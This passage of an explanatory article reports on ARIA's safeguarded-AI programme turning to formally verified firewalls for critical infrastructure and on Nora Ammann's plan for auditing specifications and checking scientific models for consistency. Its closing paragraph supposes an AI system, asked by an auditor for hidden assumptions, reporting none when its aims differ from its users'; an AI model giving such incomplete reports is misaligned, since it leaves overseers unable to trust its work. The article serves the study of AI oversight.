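ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, because it considered the need most urgent there. According to its programme page, ARIA changed course because AI capabilities had advanced faster than it had projected. It had also hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but says that events proved this wrong.

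Dalrymple adds that IT projects produce feedback much faster, which matters if AI changes society sooner than expected. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board.

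These reasons do not include a failure of world modelling. ARIA let the existing projects on physical systems run to their planned end, and it still intends to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

The move takes the programme into a field where formal checks cover more of the model. People wrote the rules of programming languages, so a verifier can use those rules directly, and a proof about a firewall can cover every message an attacker might send. But software runs on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of that hardware. For example, a program that repeatedly reads one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows, an effect that a model of the software alone would not include.

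Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. She expects AI systems to produce proofs on such a scale that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and tools that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs.

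For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the climate or the economy, Ammann has the more modest aim of making them easier to audit and combine, without certifying AI systems to act on their own. The evidence in these fields comes from many kinds of source, and scientists are often unsure what causes what. She says this may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

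A computer can check a model for contradictions among thousands of assumptions that nobody has time to compare by hand. Suppose one part of an epidemic model predicts 2,000 infections a day and assumes that 5 per cent of patients need a hospital bed, which makes 100 admissions a day, but another part, written by a different team, plans for 40. A consistency check can find the contradiction, but it can't show which team is wrong. If both teams have overlooked a new variant of the virus, their figures may agree perfectly and both be too low. Such agreement is close to what Smith called "relative consistency" in 1985.

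Ammann's plan assumes that AI systems can do much of the formal work without anyone having to trust them blindly. She lists how much they can help as an open question, since this still depends on how reliable they are and how far they share their users' aims. Both matter very little for writing proofs, because a small program can reject a bad proof, but much more when an auditor asks an AI system for hidden assumptions and it reports none.
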